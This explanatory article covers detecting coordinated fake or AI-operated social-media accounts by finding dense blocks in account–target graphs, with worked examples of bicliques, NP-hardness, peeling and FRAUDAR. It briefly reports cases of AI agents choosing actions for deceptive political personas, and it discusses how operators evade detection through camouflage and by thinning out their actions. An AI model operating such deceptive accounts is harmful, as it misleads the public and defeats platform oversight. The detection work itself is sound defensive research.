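# Finding Coordinated AI-Operated Accounts by Searching for Dense Blocks in Account–Target Graphs

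## Accounts, targets and the blocks that coordination leaves

Coordinated-account detection is the search for groups of social-media accounts that act together, often so that a few people can pass for a crowd. An influence operation, which is a covert campaign to sway public opinion, may use hundreds of accounts to like, repost and comment on the same material. Sellers of fake followers and fake reviews work similarly. Any one of these accounts can look ordinary, but the group is easier to spot because its members keep acting on the same things. An analyst can look for that overlap by drawing a graph with accounts on the left, the posts, pages or links they act on to the right, and a line for each action. Where a set of accounts shares a set of targets, the lines between them form a dense block.

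Most early tools judged one profile at a time, which can miss coordination. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of username changes. One account changing its username is unremarkable, but a group of accounts swapping usernames in rotation is unlikely to be a coincidence. Operators also mix automated accounts with human-run ones, and *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated Telegram for testing detectors, gives this as the reason researchers turned from studying single accounts to studying coordination between them.

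### Coordinated, deceptive, run by AI

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018, when it announced action against Russia's Internet Research Agency. According to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), the first definition covered pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In October 2019 the company added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. Meta's current policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, keeps false identities at the centre and adds that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that they mainly seek to manipulate public debate. In every version, the core is accounts acting together while deceiving others about who they are or whether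 they are independent.

An AI-operated account is one where a model rather than a person chooses the actions. A person who pastes a chatbot's reply into a comment box still operates the account. Anthropic described a clear case in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). A commercial operator ran over a hundred accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook, each with its own political persona, and used Anthropic's model Claude to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. A larger case became public in September 2026. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, had AI agents running about 1,000 fake accounts, according to *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents...* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), which summarised a New York Times investigation into campaigns by Chinese, Iranian and Israeli groups. IntelEye says this was defensive research.

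Whether a suspicious group of accounts is coordinated, whether it is deceptive and whether AI runs it are separate questions, and real cases come in most combinations. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, with no intention of going, and the rally had rows of empty seats. The teenagers were certainly coordinated, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because they used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. Mannocci and colleagues discuss this case alongside that of Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities from their governments. Those protesters were coordinated and, as far as identity goes, inauthentic, but hardly harmful. Pacheco and colleagues found likely bots working alongside humans in the same malicious campaigns.

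Searching for dense blocks addresses only whether accounts are coordinated. Mannocci and colleagues distinguish detection, which identifies groups from users and their actions, from characterisation, which examines who the actors in those groups are and what they want, for instance by computing each account's bot score. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have had good results in finding coordinated behaviour but only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

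### From a log of actions to a matrix

Analysts build an account–target graph from a platform's log of actions. Mannocci and colleagues describe each log entry by the type of action, the user it affects, the content involved, and the time. To build the graph, an analyst picks a type of action (say, reposts during one week), makes the accounts one set of nodes and the reposted items the other, and draws an edge between each account and every item it reposted. The graph is bipartite, meaning that every edge joins a node in one set to a node in the other. A target can be anything an account acts on, such as a post, a page, a link, or another account.

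The same information fits in a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each account and a column for each target. The entry is 1 if the account acted on the target at least once. Here is a toy case with eight accounts and six posts. One operator controls accounts A to E and wants to promote posts 1 to 4. F, G and H are ordinary people, and F strongly supports the cause.

| Account | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 | Post 6 |
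|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (controlled) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (controlled) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (controlled) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D (controlled) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E (controlled) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G (ordinary) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H (ordinary) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The labels in brackets are the true ones, which a detector is not given. D and E each skipped one of the four posts. B's action on post 6 and D's on post 5 are camouflage, meaning actions on unrelated targets that make a controlled account look ordinary.

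The matrix omits the times of actions and treats one repost the same as thirty. Detectors such as CopyCatch, which Facebook used against fake Likes, add the times back. Pacheco and colleagues allow weighted edges because sharing the same image many times is a stronger signal than sharing it once. They also discard accounts with very little activity before they start, because two or three actions are too few to compare. The construction is the same whether people or AI agents run the accounts. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built the same kind of graph for simulated AI agents, linking each agent to the posts it reshared.

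### Objects and resources

Two kinds of column are common. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (Ban and Duan, 2018) distinguishes account–object graphs from account–resource graphs. Objects are the things whose standing the operator wants to change, such as a post, a product or an account that markets itself as popular. Resources are what the accounts use to reach the platform, such as IP addresses, device identifiers and timestamps, where each minute can be its own column. Usernames can also be columns. Pacheco and colleagues linked Twitter accounts to the usernames they had held, and found one username that 23 accounts took up within five days.

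A busy column means opposite things in the two graphs. Thousands of people follow a celebrity, so two accounts that both do so have told an analyst almost nothing. Thousands of accounts behind one IP address are another matter. Ban and Duan therefore score the columns in opposite directions. With $|E|$ for the number of edges in the whole graph, $|I(m)|$ for the number of accounts linked to target $m$, and $c$ for a small constant, an object gets

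$$f(m)=\log\frac{|E|}{|I(m)|+c}$$

and a resource gets

$$f(m)=\log\left(|I(m)|+c\right).$$

The toy matrix has 29 edges. Post 4 has seven accounts and post 6 has two, so if $c$ is negligible and the logarithm is natural, post 4 scores 1.42 and post 6 scores 2.67. Sharing the obscure post is therefore stronger evidence of coordination. If the same two columns were IP addresses, the scores would be 1.95 and 0.69. Many researchers apply the first idea as inverse document frequency (IDF), a weighting from text search. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) lists IDF among the standard corrections for popular actions.

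Operators have a harder time removing signs of coordination from resource graphs, but innocent people appear in these graphs too. Ban and Duan mention ordinary users who share an address or a device with a fraud group. Object graphs can also contain links that users didn't choose. Ban and Duan observed that the system on one popular Chinese microblogging site sometimes made users follow accounts.

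### Measuring a block

A block is any set of accounts, any set of targets, and the edges between them. If every account has an edge to every target, the block is a biclique. In the toy matrix, accounts A, B, C and F and posts 1 to 4 form the largest biclique, with 16 edges. It is easy to spot by eye, but finding the biclique with the most edges is NP-complete in general, which means no known method is fast on every large graph.

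Bicliques are brittle, since one missing edge breaks them. The operator's real block, A to E with posts 1 to 4, is not a biclique, because D and E each missed a post. It is a quasi-biclique: a block in which at least a stated fraction of the possible edges is present. That fraction is the edge density,

$$\text{edge density}=\frac{\text{edges present}}{\text{accounts}\times\text{targets}},$$

which here is 18/20, or 0.9. Ban and Duan call the same quantity synchrony and reach it another way, as the average share of the block's targets that each account hits. B's and D's camouflage makes no difference to it, because those edges fall in columns outside the block. An analyst who carelessly included posts 5 and 6 would get 20/30, or 0.67.

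Edge density has an obvious weakness as something to maximise. A single edge between one account and one post has an edge density of 1. So peeling methods, which strip away the least connected node again and again, use average-degree density instead:

$$\text{average-degree density}=\frac{\text{edges present}}{\text{accounts}+\text{targets}}.$$

By this measure, which favours larger blocks, the lone edge scores only 1/2. The biclique of A, B, C and F with posts 1 to 4 scores 16/8 = 2.0. Adding D and E lowers the edge density from 1 to 22/24, about 0.92, but raises the average-degree density to 22/10 = 2.2, the highest of any block in the toy graph.

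### Scoring a detector

Suppose one detector returns the largest biclique and flags its four accounts, A, B, C and F. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated. Three of the four are, so precision is 3/4. Recall is the share of coordinated accounts that the detector flags. It flags three of the operator's five, so recall is 3/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.67 here. The false-positive rate is the share of uncoordinated accounts that the detector flags. It flags one of the three (F, but not G or H), so the rate is 1/3.

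A second detector looks for the largest quasi-biclique with an edge density of at least 0.9 and returns accounts A to F with posts 1 to 4.

| Detector | Accounts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest biclique | A, B, C, F | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Largest quasi-biclique, density at least 0.9 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

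Allowing a few gaps brings D and E back into the block, but it doesn't help with F. F's row is identical to A's across posts 1 to 4, so no measure of density on those four columns can distinguish the two accounts. Clearing F would require other evidence, such as a resource graph or the account's history.

### Why an operator leaves a block at all

The approach relies on an assumption stated in *Beyond Disinformation*, that legitimate users usually show some individuality in what they do online. Pacheco and colleagues accordingly treat a "surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. It isn't obvious why an operator's accounts would lack independence, since in principle each could interact with one target and never appear again.

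Accounts cost money, so operators reuse them. Suppose an operator wants 40 accounts to act on each of 20 posts, or 800 actions in all. Using a new account for every action would take 800 accounts, and no two of them would have more than one post in common. A pool of 50 accounts, with ten sitting out each post, could perform the same number of actions far more cheaply, but it would leave a block of 50 accounts by 20 posts with 80% of its possible edges present.

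How much the operator saves by using fewer accounts depends on the price of an account, and part of that price is public. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track what vendors charge for the text-message verification that a new account needs. Their announcement, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), gives averages of \$4.93 in Japan, \$0.26 in the United States and \$0.10 in the United Kingdom. At the Japanese price, the operator would pay about \$3,940 to verify 800 accounts and \$247 to verify 50. At the American price, verifying 800 would cost \$208, too little to deter an operator, and verifying 50 would cost \$13.

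Paying for verification is only the first step in getting a usable account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. According to its co-founder in The Jerusalem Post, IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts to end up with about 1,000 that worked. To persuade anyone, an account also needs a believable persona and some history, and an operator who has built those has good reason to use the account again. Operators have the same reason to reuse phone numbers, addresses and working hours, so blocks appear in resource graphs too.

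Ban and Duan overstate the case when they write that fraud groups "inevitably" end up synchronised for these reasons. Reuse saves money, but an operator with cheap enough accounts can give up some of that saving and spread the actions more thinly. AI agents may also make convincing personas cheaper to maintain, which is one of the worries behind *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025).

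### A larger example

Eight accounts are too few to show what happens at the scale of a platform, so this example uses 10,000 accounts and 2,000 targets, which makes 20 million possible edges. Ordinary behaviour is random, with each edge present with probability 0.01, independently of the others. That gives about 200,000 background edges, so an average account acts on 20 targets and an average target draws 100 accounts. The graph also contains the operator's block from the last example, which has 50 accounts, 20 targets and 800 of its 1,000 possible edges. Chance alone would put about 10 edges there.

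The block contains only 0.5% of the accounts, 1% of the targets and 0.4% of the edges. If the controlled accounts also act on all other targets at the background rate, each touches about 36 targets, compared with 20 for an ordinary account. On a real platform that difference would hardly stand out, because a small fraction of users produces most of the activity. The overlap between accounts stands out far more. Two ordinary accounts share 0.2 targets on average ($2{,}000\times0.01^2$), while two controlled accounts share about 13, nearly all of them inside the block.

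Some detectors behave quite differently when the background is sparser, so a second version of the example lowers the background probability to 0.001 and keeps the block unchanged. An ordinary account then touches two targets instead of 20, the graph has about 20,000 background edges, and the operator's 800 edges make up nearly 4% of the total.

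## Why the largest complete block is hard to find

The simplest thing to look for in an account–target graph is its largest biclique. In the toy matrix, brute force is enough. For any set of posts, the best accounts to pair with it are all those that acted on every post in the set, so an analyst only has to check $2^6=64$ sets of posts. The larger example has 2,000 targets and therefore $2^{2000}$ sets, a 603-digit number that is far too large for any computer to check them all. Whether a shortcut exists depends on what "largest" means, and for the most useful meaning, probably no shortcut works on every graph.

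### What NP-completeness means

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" is quick to check given a solution. "Does this graph contain a biclique with at least 1,000 edges?" is in NP because, given the biclique, anyone can quickly confirm that no edge is missing and count its edges.

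A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for all of them. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching the whole Facebook graph for a clique of 300 users, meaning 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

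Whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow published *Open No More* on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes they differ. If they do, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. AI systems proved many other results in theoretical computer science that autumn, but Fortnow thought OpenAI's big October release brought this question no closer to an answer.

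### Counting nodes or counting edges

Peeters (2003), in *The maximum edge biclique problem is NP-complete*, compares three versions of the problem, which differ only in what they maximise.

| What to maximise | Complexity | Best in the toy matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes (accounts + targets) | Polynomial time | 8 nodes, with several ties |
| Nodes, with as many accounts as targets ("balanced") | NP-complete | 4 accounts and 4 posts |
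| Edges (accounts × targets) | NP-complete | 16 edges |

The biclique with the most nodes can be found efficiently from the missing edges. If account A never acted on post 5, no biclique can contain both. The toy matrix has six such pairs with no node in common: A–5, C–6, D–3, E–2, G–4 and H–1. A biclique must leave out at least one node from each pair, so it can keep at most 8 of the 14 nodes. A set of pairs that share no nodes is called a matching, and König's theorem, from 1931, guarantees that some biclique reaches the limit set by the largest matching. An algorithm can find the largest matching in polynomial time by starting with any matching and repeatedly rearranging its pairs to make room for one more, until no rearrangement helps.

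The matching can also be used to find the biclique. A search starts from the unmatched accounts, B and F. It goes from each account to every post that account didn't act on, then from each of those posts to its partner in the matching, and repeats until it reaches nothing new. This reaches accounts A, B, C and F and posts 5 and 6. The biclique consists of the accounts reached and the posts not reached, which are A, B, C and F with posts 1 to 4.

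That is also the biclique with the most edges, but only by luck. Post 4 and its seven accounts also total 8 nodes, as do all eight accounts and no posts. In the larger example, the largest biclique by node count would be all 10,000 accounts and no targets. If an analyst requires at least one node from each side, it would be a single promoted post and the about 160 accounts that acted on it, three-quarters of them ordinary.

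Requiring equal numbers of accounts and targets rules out such lopsided answers, but if an operator had 50 accounts and 20 targets, the result would miss at least 30 of the accounts. The problem with this requirement is also NP-complete, as David Johnson showed in a 1987 proof. Maximizing the number of edges is closer to what an analyst wants, since adding a target to a block of 50 accounts adds 50 edges. This version is NP-complete too, which several researchers had guessed before Peeters proved it.

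### Peeters's reduction

Peeters shows how to turn any question about cliques into a question about bicliques. Suppose someone wants to know whether a friendship graph of $2K$ people contains a clique of $K$. (Adding dummy people to the graph covers the other sizes.) The steps are:

1. Make every person an account.
2. Make every friendship a target, and give each account an edge to every friendship that the person is *not* part of.
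3. Add $\tfrac12K^2-K$ extra targets, and give every account an edge to all of them.

Now choose any set of accounts. The targets they all share are the extra ones plus the friendships between people who were left out. So the best biclique with these accounts has

$$(\text{people chosen})\times\left(\tfrac12K^2-K+\text{friendships among the people left out}\right)$$

edges. If the friendship graph contains a clique of $K$ people, leave those people out and choose the other $K$. The clique has $\tfrac12K(K-1)$ friendships, which brings the total to $K^3-\tfrac32K^2$ edges. Peeters then proves that without such a clique, every choice falls short of this number.

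With eight people and $K=4$, there are four extra targets and the number to reach is 40. The table shows the highest number possible for each choice if no four of the eight people are all friends with each other.

| People chosen | People left out | Most friendships among those left out | Most edges in a biclique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 2 × 16 = 32 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 × 12 = 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 × 9 = 36 |
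| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 × 7 = 35 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 × 5 = 30 |

Choosing one, seven or eight people does no better. A biclique with 40 edges therefore exists exactly when the clique does. The new graph is only polynomially larger than the old one, so a fast algorithm for the biclique with the most edges would also find Fortnow's 300 friends.

### Settling for a nearly largest biclique

An analyst might accept a biclique half or even a tenth as large as the best one. An algorithm approximates the problem within a factor $c$ if its answer always has at least $1/c$ of the maximum number of edges. One crude method is to take the node with the most edges and all its neighbours. If the largest biclique has $a$ accounts and $b$ targets, some node has at least $\max(a,b)$ edges, so this method is within a factor of $\min(a,b)$, which can be as large as $n/2$ in a graph with $n$ nodes.

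It may be impossible to do much better than the crude method in polynomial time. Manurangsi (2017), in *Inapproximability of Maximum Biclique Problems, Minimum k-Cut and Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, proved under two assumptions that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the largest biclique within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. This holds whether the goal is the biclique with the most edges or the largest one with equal sides. The best algorithms Manurangsi knew of improve on the crude method only by factors that grow like a power of $\log n$.

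One assumption is that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Manurangsi needs this because one step of the proof uses randomness. The other is the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, which is about finding a small, close-knit group in a graph. Take a graph in which every node has the same total edge weight $d$. The expansion of a small set $S$ of nodes is the share of its edge weight that leads outside:

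$$\Phi(S)=\frac{\text{weight of edges leaving }S}{d\,|S|}.$$

The task is to distinguish two kinds of graph. In one kind, some set containing a fraction $\delta$ of the nodes has expansion at most $\eta$, so nearly all its edges stay inside. In the other, every set of that size has expansion at least $1-\eta$. The hypothesis is that for every $\eta>0$, this task is NP-hard for some $\delta$, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

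The Small Set Expansion Hypothesis appears to be unsettled. It implies the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns constraints on pairs of variables where the value of one fixes the value of the other. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes a version checked by computer in the Lean language. This proof doesn't settle the hypothesis, because the conjecture isn't known to imply it. *Reductions Between Expansion Problems* (Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani, 2010) showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a stronger form of the conjecture, restricted to instances that themselves expand well. In November 2026, *Flows in High Degree Places* (Hershkowitz and Huang, 2026) still assumed the hypothesis to prove a result about spanning trees, and called it a standard assumption.

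Some weaker results on approximating bicliques rest on other assumptions, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c>0$. OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms in October 2026 that refute it, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported. An earlier biclique bound by Manurangsi depended on the hypothesis, but the $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ result doesn't.

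The new algorithms are only slightly faster than $2^{cn}$, and many of the old conclusions may still hold. *Hardness of approximation of the Balanced Complete Bipartite Subgraph problem* (Feige and Kogan, 2004) assumed only that 3-SAT takes longer than about $2^{n^{3/4}}$, which the new algorithms don't contradict. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) rederived many of the affected bounds from an older and weaker hypothesis, with a small loss in the exponent.

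### Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

If their assumptions hold, these results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every graph. Particular graphs, and even typical ones, may still be easy. Difficulty on random graphs is a separate question with its own conjectures. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow recommends treating NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, since good tools now solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems.

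One workaround is to fix the number of targets in the biclique. To find the largest group of accounts sharing $m$ targets, an analyst can try every set of $m$ targets, and for any fixed $m$ the number of sets is polynomial in the total number of targets. With 2,000 targets there are about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion triples, which a computer can handle. But there are about $4\times10^{47}$ sets of 20, so trying every set is impractical for a block as wide as the operator's, even though the number of sets is still polynomial.

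A sparse background helps much more. Suppose an analyst searching the larger example wants only bicliques with at least ten accounts. Two ordinary targets have one account in common on average, while two of the operator's targets have about 33. Of the 2 million pairs of targets, only the 190 inside the block are likely to have ten or more accounts in common. Every larger set must be built from those pairs, so the search shrinks from $2^{2000}$ sets to at most $2^{20}$, about a million, which a laptop could check in seconds. Sparsity helps less on real platforms, because two popular posts can easily have thousands of ordinary accounts in common.

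Published solvers show the same gap between theory and practice. Yet Another Math Programming Consultant's *maximum edge biclique problem* (2016) applies a general-purpose optimiser to a graph with 100 nodes on each side and 2,000 edges. The optimiser found the largest biclique in 25 seconds and proved in 7 minutes that nothing larger existed. More recently, *Theoretically and Practically Efficient Maximum Biclique Search*, by Dai, Li and colleagues, presented two specialised exact algorithms. The better one has a worst-case time that grows as $1.348^n$. At 200 nodes, the size of the 2016 graph, this is around $10^{26}$, so the guarantee alone would be useless. But the algorithms' pruning rules make the search orders of magnitude faster on dense real graphs.

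Size alone does not make the problem hard either. *Tabu search with graph reduction* describes a method for the balanced version that combines trial-and-error search with rules for discarding parts of the graph. The method reached the optimum on 14 of 25 very large, sparse graphs from a public collection of real networks. The other 11 were left without a confirmed optimum, and nobody could have predicted which ones they would be.

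### Missing edges

Even an instant solver would have a problem with noise. Suppose that all 50 of an operator's accounts really did act on all 20 targets, and that the analyst's data include each of these 1,000 actions with probability 0.95. The recorded block is complete with probability

$$0.95^{1000}\approx5\times10^{-23}.$$

Edges go missing because platforms delete posts and suspend accounts, researchers often get only a sample of the data, and operators don't use every account every day.

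In the larger example, each of the block's possible edges is present with probability 0.8. An account therefore touches all 20 targets with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.012, and the expected number of such accounts is only about 0.6. A rough count of the bicliques of each shape expected by chance suggests that the largest one inside the block has around 200 edges, for instance 22 accounts by 9 targets. Even a perfect solver would return only about a quarter of the operator's 800 edges and at best about half of the accounts.

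A search for the biclique with the most edges might return a single post and the accounts that liked it. One promoted post and its 160 or so accounts form a biclique with about 160 edges, not many fewer than the largest biclique within the operator's block. On a real platform, a popular post with 5,000 likes forms a biclique with 5,000 edges, which is more than the operator's block would have even if every edge were present. Analysts who search for bicliques by edge count have to set a minimum number of targets to avoid this.

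Noise also increases the number of answers. If 20 accounts share a set of 20 targets but each account misses a different one, the block has 380 of its 400 possible edges, an edge density of 0.95. Its largest biclique has only 10 accounts and 10 targets, and 184,756 different bicliques tie for that size. An analyst who searches instead for every maximal biclique, meaning one that no further node can join, will find over a million, all of them parts of the same group.

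The largest biclique would be the wrong thing to look for in noisy data, even if P equaled NP and a practical algorithm could find it.

### Relaxing the problem

The most direct way to handle noise is to allow missing edges and search for a large quasi-biclique, as the second detector did in the toy example, but this search is still hard. One version gives every present edge a score of 1, subtracts a penalty for every missing edge, and looks for the block with the highest total. If the penalty is larger than the number of edges in the graph, a single missing edge outweighs all the present ones, and the problem becomes the same as Peeters's. Pandey, Sharma and Jain (2020), in *Maximum Weighted Edge Biclique Problem on Bipartite Graphs*, proved more generally that finding the biclique with the highest total weight is NP-complete even when every possible edge is present. Practical quasi-biclique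 detectors therefore tend to rely on heuristics.

Another option is to restrict the pattern. Ban and Duan look for half-isolated bicliques, in which at most one side has edges to the rest of the graph. They reason that an operator can easily make controlled accounts act on unrelated targets, but can't easily make strangers act on the promoted ones. So the accounts may have outside edges while the targets have none. A half-isolated biclique is maximal if no larger one contains it. Ban and Duan prove that an algorithm can list all the maximal ones in time proportional to the size of the graph.

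The reason it is so much easier is that if the targets have no outside edges, they must all have exactly the same list of accounts. Instead of trying combinations of targets, the algorithm only has to group identical lists. Ban and Duan do this with a data structure they call an S-tree:

1. For each target, list the accounts that acted on it.
2. Give each account a total score by adding up the scores of its targets, using the formulas that make obscure objects or crowded resources count for more.
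3. Sort every list from the highest-scoring account to the lowest.
4. Enter each list into a tree as a path from the root, one account per step. Lists that begin with the same accounts share the start of their path, and each step keeps a record of which targets passed through it.

Targets with identical lists follow the same path to the end. In the toy matrix, the scores put the accounts in the order B, F, D, A, C, E, H, G. The lists for posts 1, 2 and 4 all begin with B, F, D, A, C, so these posts share five steps, and the tree yields a biclique of five accounts and three posts. Post 3 leaves the shared path after F because D is not in its list. Lists can differ near the end and still share most of a path, but a missing account near the top splits the path early.

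The strict condition for a half-isolated biclique is easily broken. In the toy matrix, the only such biclique with at least two nodes on each side consists of accounts A and C with posts 1 to 4, because A and C have identical rows. In the larger example, each promoted target also draws about 100 ordinary accounts, so the operator's block doesn't qualify. Ban and Duan therefore extend the method to near-bicliques for use on real data. They assume that outsiders seldom engage with the targets, which is reasonable for paid followers of an obscure account but fits an influence operation poorly, because its purpose is to get ordinary people to join in.

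The last option is to change the objective to average-degree density. This measure needs no rule about how many edges may be missing, because each missing edge lowers the score only slightly. It also avoids the computational hardness, because an algorithm can find the block with the highest score exactly, in polynomial time, on any graph.

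## Peeling the graph down to its densest block

Average-degree density also avoids the lopsided blocks that a search by edge count can return, such as one popular post and all the accounts that liked it. A post with 5,000 likes scores 5,000/5,001, just under 1, while the operator's block in the larger example scores 800/70, or about 11.4.

### Finding the densest block exactly

The densest subgraph problem is to find the set of nodes with the highest average-degree density. *A Survey on the Densest Subgraph Problem and its Variants* (Lanciano, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2023) traces exact polynomial-time algorithms for it back to 1979. The classic one, Goldberg's from 1984, takes a trial density $\beta$ and checks whether any block is denser. Each edge inside a set $S$ adds 1 to the set's score and each node subtracts $\beta$, so a set with $e(S)$ edges scores $e(S)-\beta|S|$. This score is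 positive exactly when $S$ is denser than $\beta$.

The most profitable set is easy to find because adding an account to it can make a target more worth keeping but never less, and the same is true of adding a target. In the biclique problem, by contrast, an account and a target with no edge between them can't both stay.

Goldberg's method turns the profit question into one about maximum flow, meaning the most that can flow from a source to a sink through pipes of limited capacity. Lanciano and colleagues give a slightly simplified version:

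1. Add a source, and connect it to every node by a pipe with a capacity of half the node's number of edges.
2. Replace every edge of the graph with two pipes of capacity ½, one in each direction.
3. Add a sink, and connect every node to it by a pipe of capacity $\beta$.

A cut divides the nodes into a source side and a sink side, and its capacity is the total capacity of the pipes that lead from the first to the second. If $S$ is the set of nodes on the source side and the graph has $m$ edges, the cut's capacity is $m+\beta|S|-e(S)$. The minimum cut therefore maximizes $e(S)-\beta|S|$, and any standard maximum-flow algorithm will find it.

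The toy matrix has 29 edges, so leaving $S$ empty gives a total of 29. With $\beta=2.1$, choosing accounts A to F and posts 1 to 4 gives $29+21-22=28$, which shows that some block is denser than 2.1. With $\beta=2.3$, no choice gives a total below 29, so no block is denser than 2.3. Repeatedly halving the interval converges on the maximum density, 2.2. The search can stop once the interval is shorter than $1/(n(n-1))$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, because two different densities can't be closer than that. For the 14 nodes of the toy graph, this takes about 12 rounds.

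This works only if the analyst lets the method choose the block's size. Finding the densest block with exactly 70 nodes is NP-hard, since a fast method for doing so could also be used to check whether a graph contains a clique of a given size. Lanciano and colleagues report that the problem is also NP-hard when the block must have at most 70 nodes or at least 70.

### Peeling

Polynomial time can still be too slow for a social network. Goldberg's method takes time proportional to $n^3$ with one standard flow algorithm. That is about $10^{12}$ steps for the 12,000 nodes of the larger example, and more than $10^{22}$ for a network with 40 million accounts.

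Moses Charikar's peeling algorithm, from 2000, is much simpler. It removes the node with the fewest remaining edges, records the density of what is left, and repeats until the graph is empty. Then it returns the densest set it recorded. In the toy matrix, accounts G and H and post 6 tie for the fewest edges at the start, and removing them in any order gives the same result.

| Node removed | Nodes left | Edges left | Average-degree density |
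|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 29 | 2.07 |
| G | 13 | 27 | 2.08 |
| H | 12 | 25 | 2.08 |
| Post 6 | 11 | 24 | 2.18 |
| Post 5 | 10 | 22 | **2.20** |
| D | 9 | 19 | 2.11 |
| E | 8 | 16 | 2.00 |

The density keeps falling after that. Peeling returns accounts A to F with posts 1 to 4, which is the true optimum. It includes F, the ordinary supporter, for the same reason the quasi-biclique detector did.

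Peeling doesn't always find the optimum, but its answer is always at least half as dense. Call the densest set $S^*$ and its density $g^*$. Every node in $S^*$ must have at least $g^*$ edges inside $S^*$, because otherwise removing it would raise the density. Now consider the moment when peeling is about to remove a node of $S^*$ for the first time:

1. The current set still contains all of $S^*$, so the node has at least $g^*$ edges in it.
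2. Peeling chose this node because no other has fewer edges. So every node in the current set has at least $g^*$ edges.
3. Adding up the edges of all the nodes counts each edge twice. The current set therefore has at least $g^*/2$ edges per node.

Peeling returns the densest set it produces along the way, so its answer is at least as dense as this one. Some graphs come arbitrarily close to this worst case, but Lanciano and colleagues say that peeling rarely does so badly in practice. An iterated version, Greedy++, peels the graph repeatedly and uses each round to adjust the removal order in the next. Chekuri, Quanrud and Torres proved that Greedy++ gets arbitrarily close to the optimum given enough rounds.

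### How FRAUDAR scores a block

In 2016, Hooi, Song and colleagues, in *FRAUDAR*, adapted peeling to detect fake followers and fake reviews. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017), in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, extended the analysis. FRAUDAR, the algorithm, gives a set $S$ of accounts and targets the score

$$g(S)=\frac{f(S)}{|S|},\qquad f(S)=\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\substack{(i,j)\in E\\ i,j\in S}}c_{ij}.$$

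Here $a_i\ge0$ measures how suspicious node $i$ is on its own, and $c_{ij}>0$ measures how suspicious the edge between $i$ and $j$ is. For example, an analyst could raise $c_{ij}$ for a review with suspicious wording. If every $a_i=0$ and every $c_{ij}=1$, the score is average-degree density.

The removal loop has four steps:

1. Start with every account and target. For each one, compute its loss, meaning how much $f$ would fall without it.
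2. Remove the node with the smallest loss.
3. Reduce the losses of its neighbours by the weights of the edges that have just disappeared.
4. Record $g$ for the remaining set and go back to step 2. When nothing is left, return the set with the highest $g$.

FRAUDAR keeps the losses at the bottom of a binary tree, the priority tree, so that it can find the smallest loss without checking every remaining node. Each branching point stores the smaller of the two values below it. The algorithm walks down from the top to find the next node to remove, and after changing a loss it walks back up to correct the stored values. Each walk takes about $\log_2|V|$ steps, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. Every edge is removed once and causes at most one update, so the total running time is $O(|E|\log|V|)$, where $|E|$ is the number of edges. On a graph with 1.47 billion edges and some 80 million nodes,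 this comes to about 40 billion steps.

The proof of the one-half guarantee still works with losses in place of edge counts. The sum of the losses counts each edge's weight twice and each node's own weight once, so it is at most $2f(S)$.

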